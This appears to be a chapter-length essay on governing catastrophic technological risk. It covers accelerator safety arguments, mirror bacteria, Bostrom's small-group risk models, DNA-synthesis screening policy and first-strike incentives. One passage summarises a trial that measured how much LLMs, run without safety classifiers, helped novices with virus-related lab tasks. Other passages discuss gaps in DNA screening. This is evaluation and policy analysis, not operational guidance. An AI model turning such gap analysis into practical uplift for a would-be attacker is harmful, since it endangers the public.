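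### Particle accelerators and cosmic rays

Physicists had the chance to make such an argument in public about particle accelerators. In 1999, shortly before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) on Long Island was due to start, letters to a magazine asked whether it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but he mentioned another possibility that he also thought implausible, that the collider might create a "strangelet", a small lump of strange matter. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) notes the irony that this attempt to calm fears appears to have started the strangelet controversy.

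A strangelet could consume the Earth only if several unlikely things were all true. Strange matter would have to be more stable than ordinary matter, and the collider would have to be able to make lumps of it. The lumps would also need a negative electric charge, because positive ones would repel nearby nuclei. Theory strongly favours a positive charge. Brookhaven, the laboratory that runs the collider, asked four physicists to examine the danger. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) reports that one of them was Wilczek, who had already taken a public position.

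Robert Jaffe, Wilczek and their two colleagues considered black holes, strangelets and a third possibility, that a collision might tip empty space into a lower-energy state. A bubble of this new state would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. In their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* they concluded that well-established physical laws firmly excluded all three. They also drew on an argument from cosmic rays, which Piet Hut and Martin Rees had first used in 1983 and which runs as follows:

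1. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space. They strike the Earth's air, the Moon and the stars all the time, often with more energy than an accelerator can produce.
2. If collisions of this kind could start a catastrophe, the natural ones would have started it already.
3. The Moon and the visible stars have survived a vast number of them.
4. The chance that any one collision starts a catastrophe must therefore be tiny, and an accelerator adds too few collisions to make a difference.

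This reasoning is attractive because it does not need a correct theory of strange matter or black holes. But it assumes that natural and artificial collisions have the same results, which may not be true for strangelets. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, whatever it creates keeps moving at high speed and may pass through the Moon without reacting. In an accelerator, two beams that meet head-on can leave their products almost at rest.

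Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz tried to fix this by considering collisions between cosmic rays in open space, where any strangelets produced could be slow enough to survive. Magnetic fields would slow the strangelets further, and newly forming stars would absorb them. If the strangelets were dangerous, they would destroy the stars, and astronomers would see more stellar explosions than they do. From this, the three physicists calculated a risk below 2 in a billion for each year that RHIC ran.

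The argument by Dar and his colleagues took about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, which is far larger than the risk being estimated. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar and his colleagues claimed to have shown safety only "beyond reasonable doubt". They conceded that somebody could always invent a hypothesis that escaped their bound. For example, strangelets might stop growing once they reached the mass of the Earth, in which case stars could contain them without any visible effect, though this would require an extremely contrived coincidence.

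In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2000) found further ways the bounds could fail. He also noted that the Brookhaven reviewers had changed their position. In a revised version, they acknowledged that strangelets with certain properties would invalidate every bound based on observation, and they said they were not trying to decide how much risk was acceptable. Kent agreed that his objections left the theoretical case for safety intact. The reviewers' refusal to set an acceptable level of risk concerns governance more than physics, because it meant somebody else needed to set one.

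### Why survival is weak evidence

In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom identified a subtler gap in the cosmic-ray argument. The argument treats the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but people could only ever observe a planet that had survived. Suppose that natural collisions destroyed half of the remaining inhabited planets every billion years. After four billion years only one in sixteen would be left, yet people on those planets would see the same unbroken record of survival as people in a universe without the danger. Scientists call this an observer-selection effect.

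Looking at other stars partly avoids the problem, since astronomers could see if something had consumed them. This helps much less with a bubble of lower-energy space, which travels at the speed of light and would arrive without warning.

Tegmark and Bostrom avoided this difficulty by asking when observers would expect to live. If disasters were frequent, few places would last until late in the universe's history, so most observers would live early. The Earth formed late compared with similar planets, which would be surprising if disasters were common. They combined this with the Brookhaven figures and concluded that accelerators posed a risk of less than one in a trillion per year.

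Ord and colleagues take this as proof that experts miss flaws in important safety arguments, since RHIC had been running for five years by then. That is fair, but the corrected bound was lower than the earlier figure for strangelets, so finding the flaw did not reveal a greater danger. This suggests that the chance of disaster given a flaw may sometimes be very small, though we cannot tell how small from one example.

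### Several arguments are better than one

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva raised the black-hole question again at higher energies. By then, advances in string theory had undermined Wilczek's reasons for thinking that accelerators could not make black holes. Most physicists expected that any tiny black hole would evaporate immediately, as Stephen Hawking had predicted. But some had proposed using the collider to test his prediction, and critics asked how the same prediction could guarantee that the test was safe.

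Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered in 2008 with an argument in three layers. Ord and colleagues describe how each covers a possible failure of the one before:

- Several different physical theories imply that small black holes decay quickly.
- If they did not decay, they would also have to lose their electric charge quickly to be a new danger. Charged ones made by cosmic rays would stop inside the Earth, which would not have survived them. A black hole that sheds charge but does not evaporate is probably inconsistent.
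- If stable, neutral black holes existed anyway, then either they would grow too slowly to consume the Earth within its natural lifetime, or they would have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

The official safety review, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), also found "no basis for any concerns" about new particles or forms of matter.

Independent arguments can greatly reduce the calculated risk. In the earlier example, a second argument might also have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both arguments are flawed is one in a million, and the total risk falls from about one in a million to about two in a billion. But arguments that rely on the same observations or assumptions can fail together, so the real improvement is likely to be smaller.

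Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg calculated that if society would tolerate no more than 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, and the chance of a serious flaw in the safety argument was as low as 1 in 10,000, then the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They were still not satisfied, because they thought this limit needed its own argument. Many physicists would presumably reply that even 0.15 per cent is absurdly high for an event that no known theory predicts. Both sides are guessing at this probability, which matters most to the estimate. CERN, the laboratory that built the collider, switched it on in September 2008.

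### What to do while the answer is uncertain

A safety argument that leaves some doubt can lead to several responses, which work under different conditions.

| Response | When it helps most | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Independent review | The danger depends on reasoning that others can check | Reviewers share the same theory, data or interests |
| Staged tests | Harm grows gradually with the size of the test | The first dangerous test is already the disaster |
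| Moratorium | More study can settle the question in a reasonable time | Competitors carry on, or nobody decides what would end it |
| Giving up one line of research | The danger is severe and other methods offer similar benefits | The work is valuable for many other purposes, or others pursue it |

Independent review is usually the cheapest check. Ord suggests that the atomic bomb project could have kept its secrets and still formed a second team to analyse the danger from scratch and a "red team" to make the strongest case against proceeding. Ord and colleagues recommend a similar contest, in which one group tries to assess the risk objectively, another tries to demonstrate it, and the two repeatedly criticize each other. Either arrangement would have been possible in 1945. The second team might have missed the same mechanism as the first, but it would not have inherited the first team's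 assumptions.

Staging helped with the accelerators. By 2008 physicists had results from RHIC, and the LHC reviewers found that these strengthened the case against strangelets. At Trinity, exploding the bomb to see what happened would not have helped. But physicists could safely measure parts of the process, such as how readily nitrogen nuclei react, and the 1946 report called for this kind of measurement.

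A moratorium makes sense if researchers will learn more about the risk in the meantime. In the "Castle Bravissimo" thought experiment, ten years of study would have settled whether the air could burn, so a pause would have had an obvious end. If no experiment could settle the question safely, a temporary pause can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

Bostrom calls a permanent halt to one line of research a limited curtailment of invention. He rejects a general halt, which would require nearly all invention everywhere to stop and would itself be a catastrophe. He favours "differential technological development", slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. This can be worthwhile even if every possible technology will eventually arrive, because it is better to have a defence before the weapon it defends against.

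Bostrom argues that scientists can have reason to stop their work even if, as they often object, somebody else would make the discovery. A researcher who had no effect on the date of a discovery would be wasting time and money, and should stop for that reason. If the work does bring the date forward, stopping delays the discovery. Even a month's delay could matter for a technology that carries a significant risk every month until people have a defence.

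### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, the biologist Katarzyna Adamala and 37 colleagues warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, and recommended giving up research toward that goal before anyone had achieved it. Many of life's molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and all known organisms use the same form of each major kind. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems and natural predators recognize their targets partly by shape, so they might fail to stop it, and it could spread through people, animals, plants and the wider environment.

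Nobody can yet make a mirror cell, and the scientists expected that doing so would take at least a decade and large investments. Several of them, including Adamala, had worked towards making one before concluding that it was too dangerous. If they are right, they found what would have been a hidden risk while people could still avoid it, and they did not have to predict all future technologies to do so. They recommended that nobody try to create mirror life unless compelling evidence showed that it would not pose extraordinary dangers, and that funders refuse to support such work.

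The formula is usually applied to arguments that a danger is small, but this argument concludes that the danger is serious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it implies a 10 per cent chance of devastation if somebody releases a mirror bacterium. A sceptic thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the argument is badly wrong, in which case the risk would be only 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is still about 7 per cent. The same doubt could greatly raise a low estimate of risk, but it makes little difference to a high one, so sceptics would need strong evidence of safety, not just gaps in the argument.

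Much of the disagreement has been about where research should stop. Mirror-image molecules could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down more slowly, and they cannot reproduce by themselves. The 2024 warning did not call for chemists to abandon them, but some of the same tools could eventually help build a whole mirror-image cell. Scientists discussed the warning at a conference at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025. That year Ting Zhu, a biochemist in China who makes mirror-image proteins, argued in *Nature* for keeping the debate about hypothetical organisms separate from research on molecules. Banning only the final organism would sacrifice little today. Extending the ban to earlier steps would add safety but sacrifice more, and its benefit depends on which steps are necessary to build the organism, which is still uncertain.

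Staged tests are a poor way to check the risks of mirror bacteria, because bacteria reproduce and a small experiment could still cause a large accident. Computer models and work on isolated molecules are safer, but they cannot fully establish how a living mirror cell would behave outside a laboratory. There is therefore no obvious experiment that would justify ending a moratorium on building the organism, and in practice the moratorium may differ little from abandoning the goal.

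Adamala and her colleagues can stop their own work, but their warning cannot bind a laboratory that disagrees with it or has never heard of it. Bostrom points out more generally that risk assessment lowers risk only if it leads to some other countermeasure. That has begun to happen here. The US policy of July 2026 denies federal money to research that would create dangerous mirror organisms, so American scientists who depend on that money now face a funding restriction as well as the warning.

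The rule does not cover everyone who might eventually do the work, in the United States or abroad. If mirror life is at least a decade away, as estimated, governments still have time to agree on a common prohibition before anyone can create it. But the estimate could be wrong, and better tools for building ordinary synthetic cells would shorten the time even if no laboratory that makes them is interested in mirror life.

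## Controlling technologies that let small groups cause mass harm

A small-group risk (Type-1) comes from the few people who want to cause a disaster, and a warning may only tell them what is possible. By contrast, the biologists who warned against mirror bacteria could expect most of their colleagues to listen, because almost nobody wants such a disaster. The size of a small-group risk depends on how many people could cause the harm, how likely each is to try and succeed, and how much damage one successful attempt would do.

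### Estimating the danger

Suppose that N people could carry out an attack, and that each has a yearly chance p of trying and succeeding. The chance that a given person does not attack is 1 − p. If people act independently, the chance that none of them attacks is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, so:

P(at least one attack in a year) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

The table sets p at one in a million, purely as an illustration, and also shows what happens if p is half as large.

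| People able to attack | Yearly chance of at least one attack | The same chance with p halved |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 39% |
| 10,000,000 | over 99.99% | 99.3% |

If the number of people able to carry out an attack grows from 10,000 to a million, an attack goes from unlikely to more likely than not, even if nobody becomes more malicious. The risk also grows over time, so even the 10,000 would have a 9.5 per cent chance of producing an attack over ten years.

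The assumption that people act independently is unrealistic in at least two ways. Attackers may work in teams. If every attack took five people, and p were each person's chance of joining a successful one, a million people would produce an average of 0.2 attacks a year instead of one. The yearly chance of at least one attack would fall from 63 to about 18 per cent. Attackers may also imitate each other. Bostrom expects that once somebody had destroyed a city, people everywhere would see it as something a person could do. For a given average number of attacks, imitation bunches them together, so both a year without any attack and a long run of attacks become more likely. The long run is the greater danger if it takes hundreds of attacks to ruin civilization.

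### Ease and destructiveness

Bostrom counts the death of 15 per cent of humanity, about 1.2 billion people today, as devastation. In his "moderately easy nukes" scenario, a team of five could build one small bomb in a year. If each bomb killed 50,000 people, an illustrative figure, it would take 24,000 bombs to reach that threshold through deaths alone. The world economy might collapse sooner, but probably not after a handful of explosions.

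In "moderately easy bio-doom", making a pathogen that can kill billions after a single release takes the same effort as making one of the bombs. Bostrom thinks civilization would then probably last only a few years in the semi-anarchic default condition. If ten teams a year succeeded, the bombs would ruin parts of ten cities, while the pathogen would almost certainly devastate the world in the first year. Ranking the two weapons only by how hard they are to make would miss this difference.

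A technology can therefore pose a small-group risk if it makes moderate harm extremely easy or extreme harm moderately easy. The danger can also grow without any change in the weapon. If a task that once took a team a year now takes one person a month, more people will attempt it and each will be able to repeat it.

### Why fewer would-be attackers may not help much

Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual, the few people willing to destroy civilization, would reduce small-group risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. In the first row of the table, halving p halves the risk, because the table describes a known technology and counts a single attack as the disaster. Bostrom's figure is lower because he is considering a technology that nobody has invented yet, so he does not know how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization.

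If the technology let an average person kill a million people, reaching 1.2 billion deaths would take about 1,200 attackers. If it let that person kill a hundred million, 12 would be enough. Bostrom suggests treating each of these powers of ten as roughly equally likely. Suppose, then, that the number of attackers needed is spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, over k powers of ten starting from one. A residual of A people, all of whom get the technology, causes devastation if A is at least the number needed:

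P(devastation) = log₁₀(A) / k

Halving A subtracts log₁₀(2), or about 0.3, from the numerator, so the probability falls by 0.3/k. That is 10 percentage points if k is 3 and 5 points if k is 6.

For example, one person in a million is 8,000 people worldwide. With k at 6, halving the residual from 8,000 to 4,000 lowers the chance of devastation from 65 to 60 per cent, a fall of 5 percentage points, or about 8 per cent of the original risk. Halving a residual of ten people also removes 5 points, but that is 30 per cent of a much smaller original risk. The point and percentage reductions are equal only when the risk starts at 100 per cent and the residual is just large enough for the most demanding technology in the range. If the residual is more than twice the top of the range, halving it does not reduce the risk.

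The even spread reflects ignorance about future weapons and is not based on data. The calculation also assumes that everyone in the residual can use the technology. When only a few specialists can, the first row of the table applies better, and reducing the number of malicious specialists lowers the risk almost in proportion. Efforts to change or screen people's motives therefore help most before a technology spreads.

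### How many people want mass death?

Bostrom cites the Aum Shinrikyo cult and Al-Qaeda as evidence that the apocalyptic residual exists. Both sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. He lists other motives that could lead an individual to destroy a city, including hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity. Some of these motives already drive malicious hackers, a few of whom have disabled city services to demand a ransom. He accepts that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon than would break into a computer, but finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual, which no punishment could deter.

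That estimate is a judgement, and it may be too high. Many terrorists use violence to get something, such as territory or the release of prisoners, and the ruin of civilization would defeat their purpose. Governments can sometimes bargain with such groups. People who want destruction for its own sake are much rarer, and they may find it harder to recruit skilled members or keep a long project secret. To count towards p, a person must want mass death, choose to act in a given year, and succeed.

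No small group has yet caused a global catastrophe, which is some reason for optimism. The task may be harder than it looks, the people who want to do it may be less competent than feared, or existing precautions may work. But the record is too short to show whether p, the annual chance that a capable person carries out an attack, is small or negligible. Suppose 10,000 people had been capable of an attack for 50 years and none had carried one out. The chance of that result would be 61 per cent if p were one in a million, and still 5 per cent if p were six in a million. Such a record would rule out a large p, but not one that would become intolerable once a million people had the ability.

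### Could a novice do the laboratory work?

Biological weapons have so far required skills that few people have. Some of these skills are tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and demonstration and can't easily pick up from a text, such as keeping a sample free of contamination or judging by eye whether cells are healthy. In a June 2026 letter to the White House, US Senator Ossoff (2026) quoted a warning from researchers and AI executives that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons might "meaningfully erode".

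*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether large language models (LLMs), the systems behind AI chatbots, help novices with real laboratory work. Its 153 participants, recruited around Boston, had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use LLMs and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet with LLMs blocked. The LLMs were the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in the summer of 2025, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

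Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks together resembled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

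The preregistered main outcome was completing all three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people in the LLM group did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily explain the difference (P = 0.759). The LLM group had a higher success rate in four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant either. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of the LLM group and 55.3 per cent of the internet group succeeded (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 per cent, a statistically significant difference. The LLM group also succeeded at this task about six days earlier.

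Because so few people had finished, the researchers added an analysis that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that an LLM made success in a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three central tasks together, the estimate was 1.32. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the LLM group reached the step.

The trial is decent evidence against a huge effect from the models of mid-2025, but it can't rule out a moderate one. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 and 40.4 per cent, but the rates they found were so low that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

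The study's evidence on tacit knowledge is mixed. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, presumably because a video can show a technique. The LLMs often gave wrong answers about DNA sequences and materials, and participants who used them more did no better at growing cells. But more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, although the researchers had expected the task to be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge. The need for tacit knowledge stopped most participants within the eight weeks, but five novices completed all three central tasks without any help from AI.

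Unlike the study's participants, a real attacker would have to set up a laboratory, acquire materials and combine the separate tasks into one project, and some of those tasks would be harder than in the study. But participants worked alone, could not ask anybody for help and had only two months, whereas Bostrom's imagined team has five people and a year. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, because later AI systems built for biology make fewer errors with sequences and users will become more skilled. If the 1.32-fold estimate applied to attackers, it would raise a yearly risk of 1 per cent to about 1.3 per cent. A larger danger would be an AI system that greatly increased the number of people able to try.

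### What each control can change

Most controls lower one of the numbers in the estimate. How long each control can last is a matter of judgement, because it depends on how quickly the technology spreads.

| Control | What it lowers | How long it can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | The number of people able to attack | Until somebody else makes the discovery |
| Control of materials and equipment | The number of people able to attack | As long as an essential ingredient stays scarce |
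| Vetting of staff | The chance that a capable person is malicious | While a few laboratories hold the skill, perhaps several years |
| Screening of DNA orders | The chance that an attempt succeeds | Until attackers can get DNA without a supplier that screens |
| Deterrence | The chance that a capable person tries | Indefinitely, but only for people who fear punishment |
| Protective technology | The harm from each attack | Until somebody finds a way around it |

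### Secrecy

An information hazard is a risk that comes from spreading true information, for instance by helping somebody cause harm. The simplest response is to keep the information secret, but Leo Szilard found that asking physicists to keep quiet about the chain reaction meant telling them why. Bostrom credits him with partial success. Some colleagues held back their papers, but others wanted the credit of publication or regarded openness as a sacred value in science.

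Wartime secrecy was much stricter, but it did not last long against a determined state. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States, with help from spies. Bostrom thinks it would have needed only another year or two without the spies. The bombing of Hiroshima had also shown physicists everywhere the most valuable fact, that such a bomb works.

The unilateralist's curse applies to secrets as well as to experiments. If 100 scientists know a dangerous result, and each has a 2 per cent chance of concluding that publication would do more good than harm, the chance that at least one publishes is about 87 per cent. In the late 1970s the American magazine *The Progressive* published secrets of the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, believed that secrecy let the officials who made the weapons avoid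 public scrutiny.

Trying and failing to keep research results secret can be worse than not trying. When scientists publicly debated whether to publish certain results on avian flu, the controversy drew more attention to the results than quiet publication would have. If one journal rejects a paper, its author can also submit it to another or post it online.

Outside nuclear physics, the law does little to stop dangerous knowledge from spreading. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 treats information about nuclear weapons as classified as soon as someone thinks of it. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets defence agencies keep an invention secret when its inventor applies for a patent, but it does not bind an inventor who never applies. US agencies tried and failed to stop the spread of strong encryption in the 1970s and 1980s.

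This record probably makes secrecy look less effective than it is, because it omits any secrets that scientists kept successfully. Secrecy works best when few people know the result and rediscovering it would take rare skill or expensive equipment. But it also withholds information from people who could use it to develop a defence. A warning that describes the danger but not the method partly avoids this problem, though if the weapon is simple enough, the warning alone may be enough for someone to work out the method.

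### Materials, equipment and staff

Controls on materials have the best record. More than seven decades after Hiroshima, Bostrom counted only nine states with nuclear weapons, and no other group is known to have had any. He partly credits treaties and other nonproliferation efforts, which were easier because producing fissile material takes a large industry. Material controls fail when the ingredients are already widely available, as in the "easy nukes" scenario, or when someone finds a substitute.

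Biology is harder to control. Microbes multiply, so an attacker may need only a small sample, and most of the necessary equipment is also used by hospitals, universities and drug companies. Enforcement is also patchy. Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* reports that US border agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it. Officials have found unlicensed laboratories by accident, and the Defense Department shipped live anthrax bacteria to other laboratories for years.

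Bostrom would restrict amateur genetic engineering, for example through licences. He would also have a few closely monitored companies sell synthetic DNA, rather than let anyone buy a machine that makes it. He doubts that the hobby's benefits, such as glow-in-the-dark house plants, justify giving more people the means to cause harm. This view may undervalue what amateurs learn or invent, but a new machine is far easier to regulate before thousands of laboratories own one.

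Staff vetting is also easiest to justify before the dangerous skill spreads beyond a few laboratories. Suppose a check catches nine out of ten attackers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everybody else. If one person in a million is an attacker, checking 10,000 specialists would turn away about 100 innocent people to guard against a 1 per cent chance that the group includes an attacker. A government might accept that to prevent a catastrophe. Checking ten million people would flag about 100,000 innocent people, catch nine attackers and miss one, who would be enough to cause a catastrophe with a pathogen like the one in the "moderately easy bio-doom" scenario.

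Screening at hiring also cannot predict what a person will believe ten years later. Bostrom recommends better monitoring inside laboratories and better whistleblower systems, which could catch some later changes in belief.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists often order DNA from companies that build it to a sequence the customer sends. The companies can screen orders by checking the sequence for signs of a dangerous pathogen or toxin and confirming that the customer is genuine. Screening is an attractive control because many different attacks would need made-to-order DNA, and most ordinary customers would hardly notice the checks.

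Nucleic acid screening began with the companies that synthesize DNA. Researchers synthesized poliovirus in 2002, which showed that the technology could be misused. By the mid-2000s, private organizations had developed screening software for companies to use voluntarily, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). A company that screens bears the cost and may lose customers to one that does not.

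In April 2024 the US government made screening a condition of research funding. Recipients of life-sciences grants had to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from approved sources, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the federal health-preparedness agency, ASPR. In May 2025 the president ordered agencies to revise or replace these rules.

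The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organization, sets out its main requirements. Anyone who receives federal life-sciences money must buy only from certified suppliers, and to be certified a supplier must:

- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified
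- verify its customers
- report suspicious orders
- keep records for at least eight years

The policy also applies to benchtop machines, which let a laboratory make DNA without ordering it from anyone. A new machine must block any job that a verified screening system has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. Violators can lose their funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

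Federal grant holders already had a screening obligation under the 2024 rules, although press accounts describe the change as a move from voluntary to mandatory screening. The main advance is in enforcement. NIST will now test suppliers and their software with simulated dangerous orders, whereas suppliers used to vouch for themselves. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, calls this real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report based on coverage in *Science*.

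The policy takes effect in stages and will be in full force only in October 2027. Much of it depends on NIST, which has to write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and run the tests. Endy doubts that the agency will get the money to do so much in so little time, and the policy makes NIST's duties subject to available funding. Guidance for an existing standard has already been delayed. In October, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported that this standard was about to require companies to judge sequences by what they do, as well as by their resemblance to a listed pathogen. Less than two weeks before the deadline, the government had not issued the guidance it had promised on how to do this.

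The policy's largest gap is that it does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. An attacker is unlikely to have federal funding, and a supplier that serves only privately funded customers has little reason to pay for screening. NTI expects that some suppliers with both kinds of customer will screen everyone, but they don't have to. As 王 reports, Kevin Esvelt of MIT also finds some of the key wording vague, and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the policy covers new machines but not the many already in use. Manufacturers may offer to replace or buy back old machines, but are not required to. Gronvall adds that scientists can alter pathogens without synthesizing DNA from scratch, so even perfect screening would leave other routes open.

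Closing the gap in the United States would take a law. National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) summarizes a bill, introduced by Senator Tom Cotton in January 2026, that would have the Commerce Department require all gene-synthesis providers to screen orders and customers. A House bill followed on 31 August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Neither had become law when NTI published its analysis on 12 November. NTI urged Congress to merge the bills and pass the result early in the session that begins in January 2027. Such a law has unusual support from the companies it would regulate. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents an open letter in favour of mandatory screening, signed by leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic,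 Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, among others. Companies that already screen would gain from a rule that binds their cheaper competitors, but their interest in the rule does not make it a bad one.

An American screening law would not cover foreign suppliers who sell only elsewhere. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) describes parallel initiatives in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. She suggests that if companies had to screen to sell to American customers, many would screen worldwide without a treaty. This could work for large exporters, but it would give small suppliers with only local customers no incentive to screen.

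In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set out screening targets for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. They want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 per cent of suppliers screened and 90 per cent of those succeeded, 72 per cent of all suppliers would catch a dangerous order, and an attacker who picked a supplier at random would have a 28 per cent chance of getting through. An attacker who knew which suppliers did not screen would get through every time, so Monrad and colleagues also want policies and published information to leave attackers unsure which suppliers those are.

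Reports of suspicious orders add protection. If an attacker tried three suppliers at random, there would be about a 2 per cent chance that none of them would detect the attempt, so the authorities would probably hear of it even if one order succeeded. This helps only if suppliers report promptly and somebody follows up.

Screening at this level would be valuable for a technology that few people can use, but not enough for one that many can use. Stopping 72 per cent of attempts would cut a yearly risk of 1 per cent to about 0.3 per cent. But with ten million capable people and p at one in a million, the chance of at least one successful attack would still be about 94 per cent. That chance would be lower if the police caught attackers after their first failed order.

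### Deterrence

Deterrence works on people who have something to lose. An extortionist wants to survive and spend the money, and a group with political aims may want to keep its supporters. Better forensic science and the eight years of supplier records would make such people easier to identify, and therefore less likely to attempt an attack. Governments can maintain this deterrence for as long as they can trace attacks.

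Deterrence does little against somebody who expects to die or welcomes punishment, so it is most useful against the larger number of people who would use a weapon for gain. It can considerably reduce the probability of an attack, but not to zero. Bostrom argues that for a sufficiently destructive technology, deterrence would be inadequate even if the police caught every attacker, since an arrest after the release of a deadly pathogen comes too late.

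### Developing the defence first

Protective technology works even if nobody knows who the attackers are or what they want. Bostrom's examples include better monitoring of disease outbreaks, stronger public health systems and improved air filters. Gronvall regards DNA screening as necessary but only one tool among many, and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. These would also help against natural epidemics, so the spending would be useful even if no attack came.

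The earlier model shows why this can achieve more than reducing the number of malicious people. If vaccines and filters cut the deaths from each attack to a tenth, devastation would take ten times as many attackers, and its probability would fall by 1/k, or about 17 percentage points if k is 6. Halving the apocalyptic residual would lower the probability by only 5 points. Cutting the residual to a tenth would do as much as the vaccines and filters, but nobody has a plausible way to do that.

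Differential technological development, which means developing defences before weapons, is especially important here because the danger continues year after year. With a million capable people and p at one in a million, each month without a defence carries about an 8 per cent chance of an attack. If the defence can't come before the weapon, shortening the gap between them still greatly reduces the risk. Bostrom adds that societies may be better able to cope if the weapon arrives later, though this depends on whether they are improving.

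The principle is hard to apply because the same work can help both defenders and attackers. Faster DNA synthesis helps vaccine developers as well as attackers, and the same is true of some gain-of-function research. Bostrom advises scientists to be wary of speeding up tools such as DNA synthesis machines, and to favour work that is mainly protective. Outbreak monitoring clearly qualifies. A study that makes a pathogen spread more easily in order to design a vaccine against it might not, since the vaccine could take years to reach everybody while the method would be available immediately.

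Some weapons may have no adequate defence, or only one that costs far more than the attack. For those, delay only postpones the danger. Bostrom thinks if the ingredients are also common and the method is public, the only remaining protection would be surveillance close enough to catch people while they are preparing.

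## Restraining powerful actors who gain by striking first

Surveillance can help a government stop its own citizens from causing a disaster, but in a powerful-actor risk (Type-2a) the government itself may cause one, out of fear rather than a wish to destroy.

### Why an ordinary government might attack

In the "safe first strike" scenario, Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which missile submarines are easy to track and nuclear weapons are more fragile, so that one explosion can destroy others over a wider area. Missile launches are also so hard to detect that neither side could fire back before the attacking missiles arrived. Whichever side struck first would survive fairly well, and the other would lose almost everything.

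The attacker might also be wrong about surviving. War planners of the time largely ignored nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause, so they might have ordered an attack that ruined their own country's harvests. The decision to strike depends on what leaders believe would happen, even if they are wrong.

A small model with invented numbers shows how fear can make an attack look sensible. Suppose a government values peace at 0 and being struck first at −100. Striking first is worth −10, because the attack would destroy most of the rival's weapons but not all. Let p be the chance that the rival will attack if the government waits. Waiting is then worth −100p on average, so striking first is better if:

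100p > 10, or p > 0.10

A government could be 85 per cent confident that its rival would not attack and still do better, on average, by striking first. If the rival could certainly retaliate, striking first would be worth −90, and the government would have to be more than 90 per cent sure of being attacked before striking made sense.

The model's probability of attack covers the whole period in which the rival might attack. If a government expects a 1 per cent risk each year for 20 years, the total is about 18 per cent. That is above the lower threshold, so a patient and pessimistic leader might strike even in a quiet year. Real leaders do not decide by averages alone, and most would recoil from killing millions of people. The model can include this reluctance as a further disadvantage of striking, which raises the threshold.

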